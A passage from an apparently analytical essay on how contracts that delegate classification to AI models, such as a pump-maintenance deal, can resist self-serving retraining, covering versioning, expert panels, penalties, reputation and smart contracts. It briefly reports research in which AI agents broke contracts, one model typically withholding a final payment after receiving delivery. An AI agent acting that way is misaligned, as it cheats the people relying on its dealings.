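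Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and a third from the particular contract's wording. A named model may therefore be good at judging whether maintenance contracts normally treat a slow leak as a failure, but worse at noticing that A and B meant something different.

B would also need the clause to cover the model that scores the sensor readings. The language model named to read the contract can decide whether a leak counts as a failure, but it doesn't score the readings. If A's own system still scores them, A can retrain that system without creating any ambiguous wording for the named model to resolve.

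Providers replace their models often, so the parties need to know which version the clause means. Arbel and Hoffman propose that a reference to "Model X" without a version should include its successors, and that parties who want to keep to one version must say so. They rely on how courts treat industry standards. In *Constellation Power Source v. Select Energy* (2006), a federal court in Connecticut held that a contract's reference to industry rules included later revisions, because the parties knew that the rules would change. But Arbel and Hoffman also cite a drafting manual by Kenneth Adams, who takes such a reference to mean the version that exists at signing unless the contract says otherwise.

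Covering a model's later versions by default makes sense when the model belongs to neither party. An industry body revises its rules for everyone who uses them, and a large AI company updates its model for reasons unrelated to B's pumps. But if Model X is A's own system, this default lets A write the revision, so B should insist on a frozen version.

Freezing the model preserves its mistakes, so A has to keep visiting any healthy pumps that the old version wrongly lists. That version may also work poorly on new kinds of pump, and somebody has to keep a working copy after the provider withdraws it.

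The protocol matters as much as the version, because the same model can give different answers when someone rephrases the question. Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed results from a critic of their approach, Jonathan Choi, who put 2,000 rephrasings of each of five disputed legal questions to GPT-4.1. The verdict changed in at most 3% of rephrasings on two questions, but split almost evenly on two others. If A can choose the phrasing, it can probably still choose the answer on the hardest questions.

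Both sides can also try the model before they sign. B could see how it classifies the doubtful pumps, then object or ask for a lower fee. Arbel and Hoffman warn that a party may dislike the model's prediction but say nothing, because objecting could end the deal and the case may never arise. If it does, a court would have to decide whether that silence counted as agreement.

Naming several models helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent, because Arbel and Hoffman found that the models' errors were strongly correlated. If three models were each right 88% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be wrong only about 4% of the time. In the extreme case where all three always made the same mistakes, the majority would be wrong 12% of the time, the same as one model. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that a panel of models lets the parties replicate and contest a result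 but doesn't verify it independently. Their own panel, which needed a strict majority, gave no answer on eight of 119 contracts, so a clause that names a panel also needs a rule for ties.

Correlated errors are a smaller problem for deterrence than for accuracy. The models can share a mistake that doesn't favor A, and A still can't choose among the models after B has bought its sensors. The correlation would matter more if A had built its own system on one of the panel's models, because the panel might then repeat A's errors.

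### Letting outsiders decide

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to use a panel of human experts for a single term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), on which billions of dollars depended. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025), and under their agreement it would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the 2019 contract, which became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". People can disagree about almost every part of that definition, including which work counts and how to measure whether a system outperforms humans at it.

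Willison (2026) traces the later changes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. A 2023 agreement reportedly treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that its earliest investors could receive. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but someone would still have to judge whether a system could earn profits it hadn't yet earned.

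Fortune reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was said to be worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI was in a similar position to A, because it decided whether the term applied and stood to gain if it did. It wouldn't have needed to retrain anything, since people would have made the decision.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. The companies thus let outsiders verify whether AGI had been reached, and made less of their agreement depend on that decision.

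The panel's job was to check a declaration OpenAI had already made. That suited Microsoft, which had little reason to want an early declaration. A panel like this wouldn't protect B, because A gains by leaving pumps off the list and never has to declare anything. For a panel to help B, each pump would have to stay on the list until the panel agreed to remove it, and B would need the right to refer new pumps to it. The parties would also have to agree who chooses the experts, because a party that picks the panel has some influence over its decisions. OpenAI's announcement didn't say who would choose them.

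In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it hadn't changed. Two months later, they amended the deal again. According to OpenAI (2026), it will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue until the end of 2030. These payments are subject to an overall cap and are "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20%. The cap is reportedly $38 billion, a figure that Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks* takes from The Information, which cited one person familiar with the deal.

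OpenAI mentioned neither AGI nor the panel in its April announcement. Willison infers that the clause no longer applies. That seems right for the revenue payments, but OpenAI didn't say there whether the panel still has a role in Microsoft's rights to research.

Nobody can change a payment by reinterpreting a word if the payment doesn't depend on what the word means. A and B can't remove that dependence entirely, because their agreement is worthwhile only if A's work depends on which pumps are at risk. An expert panel would also be too expensive for them. Each useful service creates 7 of joint value, so a ruling that cost more than 7 per pump would cost more than the service is worth.

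### Settling under the old model

A could use its new model for its own work but keep settling its duties to B under the model it had at signing. Companies do something similar when a frozen accounting clause makes them keep a second set of books for their lender. A would order parts and plan its mechanics' routes with the new model, but under the old one it would still owe 20 services and be allowed five surcharges. A's gain from retraining would fall from 34 to zero, and B wouldn't have to prove why A had retrained.

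A would also lose its automatic reward for an honest discovery. If the eight pumps are healthy, A still owes eight pointless visits, but the two sides can bargain over them. The visits cost A 24 and are worth nothing to B, so both gain if A pays B any price between 0 and 24 to be released from them. At a price of 12, each gains 12. If the pumps do need service, B would want at least 80 to give up the visits and A would pay no more than 24, so they wouldn't make a deal.

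This works only if B knows what condition the pumps are in. Otherwise A could offer 12 and falsely claim that all eight are healthy. B should accept only if it thinks the chance that the pumps need service is below 15%, because 15% of 80 is 12.

A could reassure B by promising to pay for any failure among the released pumps. The promise would cost A almost nothing if the pumps were healthy, and about 80 on average if they needed service. An agent that sincerely believed a slanted model might make the promise too, but B would then recover its losses as the pumps failed. Both sides can see when a pump seizes, so they don't need A's model to work out what A owes.

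This combination seems to suit the pump agreement, because B never has to show what A intended. It gets harder to run as the old model ages, because it may be unable to use readings from new sensors. The parties could set a date for switching to a newer model and renegotiate the fee at the same time, before B buys its next set of sensors.

### Reading doubt against the party that retrained

Under the rule of *contra proferentem*, a court that can't otherwise settle what a term means reads it against the party that drafted it. Insurers can lose cases this way because they usually write the policies. One justification for the rule is that the drafter could have avoided the doubt by writing more clearly.

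A and B could agree on a similar rule for retraining. If the old and new models classified a pump differently and nobody could show which was right, the classification that favoured B would apply. The eight dropped pumps would go back on the list and the five extra surcharges would disappear, unless A had good evidence for its changes. A could still benefit from a discovery it could prove, for instance by opening a few bearings and finding no wear. The party that retrains can usually collect such evidence most easily.

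The rule penalises honest updates that leave room for doubt. Suppose a new model removes eight doubtful pumps from the list and adds eight other doubtful ones. The list still has 20 pumps, but if B gets the benefit of every doubt, A has to service 28. A would pay 24 more because of a change that favoured neither side, so it might put off retraining even when the new model was better. The parties could reduce this problem by applying the rule only when the doubtful changes, taken together, favour A.

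A may not have chosen the update. If its system runs on another company's language model, that company may replace the model without asking A. Resolving the doubt against A would still give A a reason to test each new version on B's pumps before relying on it.

Writing the rule into the contract would be safer than hoping that a court extends the old doctrine. Arbel and Hoffman point out that *contra proferentem*, like the other tools courts use to interpret contracts, presupposes a human whose intentions the court is trying to find. If two AI agents had drafted the pump agreement, a court might not know whose intentions to look for.

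### Penalties

The less likely B is to catch A, the larger the penalty has to be. If B is certain to catch A, a penalty of 34 cancels A's gain. If B has a one-in-four chance, A's expected penalty is only a quarter of the full penalty, so the full penalty has to be 136.

Ordinary compensation can deter A when detection is likely. A gains 34 and B loses 90, so having to compensate B in full deters A if B's chance of finding out is above 34/90, or about 38%. If that chance is one in four, A expects to pay 22.50 and still comes out ahead.

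A court might not enforce a penalty of 136, though. American courts generally enforce a fixed sum for breach if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is meant to punish, and 136 is well above B's loss of 90. The penalty would also leave B 46 better off than if A had never cheated, which gives B a reason to make accusations. The parties could remove that reason by sending the part above 90 to somebody else, such as a charity.

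Penalties can also discourage honest updates. If A honestly finds that eight pumps are healthy, it saves 24. But if the chance that an arbitrator will mistake the update for a self-serving one is above about 18%, the expected penalty exceeds the saving and A does better to keep the old model. For an update that saves only 3, the threshold is about 2%.

B needs evidence good enough to keep the rate of penalties for honest updates below these limits. If the two boundaries move independently and are equally likely to go either way, both will move in A's favour in a quarter of honest updates. An arbitrator who penalised A whenever that happened would punish honest updates often enough to stop A from making them. Penalties are more suitable when B has records of how A chose the model.

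### Repeat business

B can also punish A by refusing to deal with it again. The threat works while A is inside what Klein calls the self-enforcing range, where A would lose more by cheating than it would gain.

Suppose A nets 50 in every period that it deals honestly with B. It can gain 34 by cheating once, after which B leaves if it finds out. Let *δ* be the weight that A gives to the next period compared with the present one. If *δ* is 0.9, for example, 50 in the next period is worth 45 to A now. All the future periods together are worth 50*δ* + 50*δ*² + …, which equals 50*δ*/(1 − *δ*). If *d* is the chance that B finds out, cheating doesn't pay as long as

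34 ≤ *d* × 50*δ*/(1 − *δ*), or *δ* ≥ 34/(34 + 50*d*).

| Chance that B finds out | Penalty that cancels A's gain | Weight on the next period that deters A without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 34 | about 0.40 |
| 1 in 2 | 68 | about 0.58 |
| 1 in 4 | 136 | about 0.73 |
| 1 in 10 | 340 | about 0.87 |

The weights are the same if A keeps using the slanted model until B catches it, because A then faces the same choice in each period.

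The weight depends on both A's patience and how likely A thinks B is to stay in business. If A values money in the next period at 95% of its present value but thinks there is a 30% chance that B will close its plant, the weight is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. That is enough to deter A if B is sure to find out, but not if B has only a one-in-four chance of finding out.

An agreement that was safe at signing can become tempting to break even if neither side does anything. Klein argues that hold-ups happen when market conditions change enough to push a relationship outside its self-enforcing range. Suppose mechanics' wages rise and each service costs A 5 instead of 3. A's honest profit falls from 50 to 10, while its gain from dropping eight pumps and adding five surcharges rises from 34 to 50. The weight needed to deter A is then about 0.83 if B is certain to find out, and about 0.95 if B has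 a one-in-four chance of finding out.

A's reputation may be worth more to it than B's business. Klein notes that other trading partners will demand better or more explicit terms from a party they know has carried out a hold-up. But they have to hear about the hold-up and believe it happened, which is difficult when A can describe the change as an improvement to its model. Wyse and colleagues add that people can start and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may have no stable reputation to protect. Customers would therefore do better to track the reputation of the agent's owner.

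AI agents seem to respond to the prospect of future business. The models in Sajja and Zimmermann's catering game broke fewer contracts when they knew they would deal with the same partner again. But their partners could easily see a missed payment or delivery.

This kind of deterrence hurts an honest A only if B leaves by mistake. If B left whenever its list got shorter, an A with a weight of 0.9 would be risking 450 of future profit to save 24, so it would keep the old model, or at least show B the evidence before making the change.

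### Fixing the things people fight over

Hart and Moore's 2008 paper gives a reason to leave less of a contract open to interpretation. They describe a contract as a reference point by which each side judges what it deserves. If the contract allows several outcomes, each side may feel entitled to a different one, and a side that feels cheated puts in less effort. A strict contract leaves less room for resentment but can't adapt to new circumstances.

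According to Hart and Moore, parties are more likely to fix the terms on which their interests conflict most, such as price, and to leave more freedom over exactly what one side delivers. An employment contract, for example, often sets the wage in advance and lets the employer choose the tasks.

A and B clash most over the number of services and surcharges, and less over which pumps A visits. They could agree on 20 services for a flat 110 and let A use its model to choose the pumps. A would net 50 however its model classified them, so it would have no reason to shorten the list, although it might favour pumps that are easy to reach. This arrangement would be less flexible. If 28 pumps needed service, eight would go without, a loss of 56. If only 12 did, A would make eight useless visits at a cost of 24.

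An AI agent may not react to unfair treatment the way Hart and Moore expect people to. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, AI buyers could pay an agreed price of 15 or name their own, and they showed no sign of treating the agreed price as binding. But the experiment tested whether agents would take too much, not whether they would work less hard after a partner had cheated them.

An agent that only maximises profit may do as little as the contract allows even when its partner treats it well. In the catering game, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment after the caterer had delivered everything. If B's agent behaves like that, A gets no extra cooperation for being fair, so it has none to lose by cheating. B's owner could give A a reason to be fair by instructing the agent to cooperate fully until A cheats and then to do only what the contract requires. The agent would need good evidence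 of cheating before it switched, or it would punish A for honest updates too.

Hart and Moore add that the losses from resentment can stand for other losses, such as those from haggling. Two AI agents could incur these other losses without feeling aggrieved, though they would probably lose less from haggling than people do.

### Giving A less to take

B can also protect itself by reducing what it would lose if it left. Klein gives the example of a builder who puts a house on land he has leased for a short term. When the lease ends, the landowner can raise the rent to reflect the cost of moving the house. A sensible builder would buy the land or sign a long lease before building.

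B's equivalent could be a long licence to the model, starting on the day of signing, which would let another contractor read the sensors. If the other contractor's service were worth 60 more to B than it cost, B's quasi-rent would fall from 90 to 30. A would probably charge a lot for the licence, because granting it would help a competitor.

Alternatively, A could pay for part of the sensors. Suppose it pays 20, half the cost, and raises its fee from 100 to 120, so that both sides still net 50. After the self-serving update, B would owe 140, including surcharges, for service worth 120. B would do better to end the agreement if it can do so before paying. Each side would then lose the 20 it had spent on sensors, so A wouldn't want to push B into leaving. B wouldn't have to show that A's list was wrong, because the agreement isn't worth 140 even if only 12 pumps need service.

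This limits what A can take but doesn't reduce it to zero, since A could still drop five pumps that need service and B would stay. B also gains some power over A, which has now invested in the sensors and may have to cut its fee if B threatens to leave. A also gains less from an honest update. If A removes eight healthy pumps from the list, B owes 130 for service worth 120, so A has to cut the fee by at least 10 to keep B as a customer. A then keeps at most 14 of the 24 it saved.

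B could instead buy the sensors in four stages, each covering 25 pumps and costing 10. If A cheated after the first stage, it would gain about 8.50 but lose the 37.50 it would have earned from the other three. It would do better to wait until B had bought the last set and then cheat, gaining the full 34. Buying in stages therefore protects B only while it still has sensors to buy, which could be indefinitely if they wear out and need replacing. Pumps that are still waiting for sensors get poorer service.

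### Contracts that enforce themselves

A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, for example by releasing a payment when a condition is met. Holden and Malani (2021) argue in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* that such programs can help parties commit not to renegotiate, and can collect agreed damages without a court. That could make a penalty of 136 workable, and could also help with the procedure Maskin and Tirole designed, which may fail if the parties can renegotiate.

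Wyse and colleagues' board game enforced its tile contracts in a simple way. If a player couldn't supply a chip it had promised, the program cut that player's score to zero, a harsher penalty than most courts would impose.

Their program could enforce these contracts because nobody could dispute a square's position or colour. The contracts in ordinary language needed a separate model as judge, and the pump agreement needs a judge too. A program can count the pumps on a list and move the money, but it can't determine which pumps belong on the list. If A's model supplies the list, the smart contract enforces A's classification faster and makes it harder to reverse.

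A frozen model could supply the list instead, and the program could stop A from replacing the model. But if the program also blocks renegotiation, B can't release A from visiting eight healthy pumps, even when both sides agree the visits are pointless. The parties could write a release procedure into the program at signing if they foresee the need for one.
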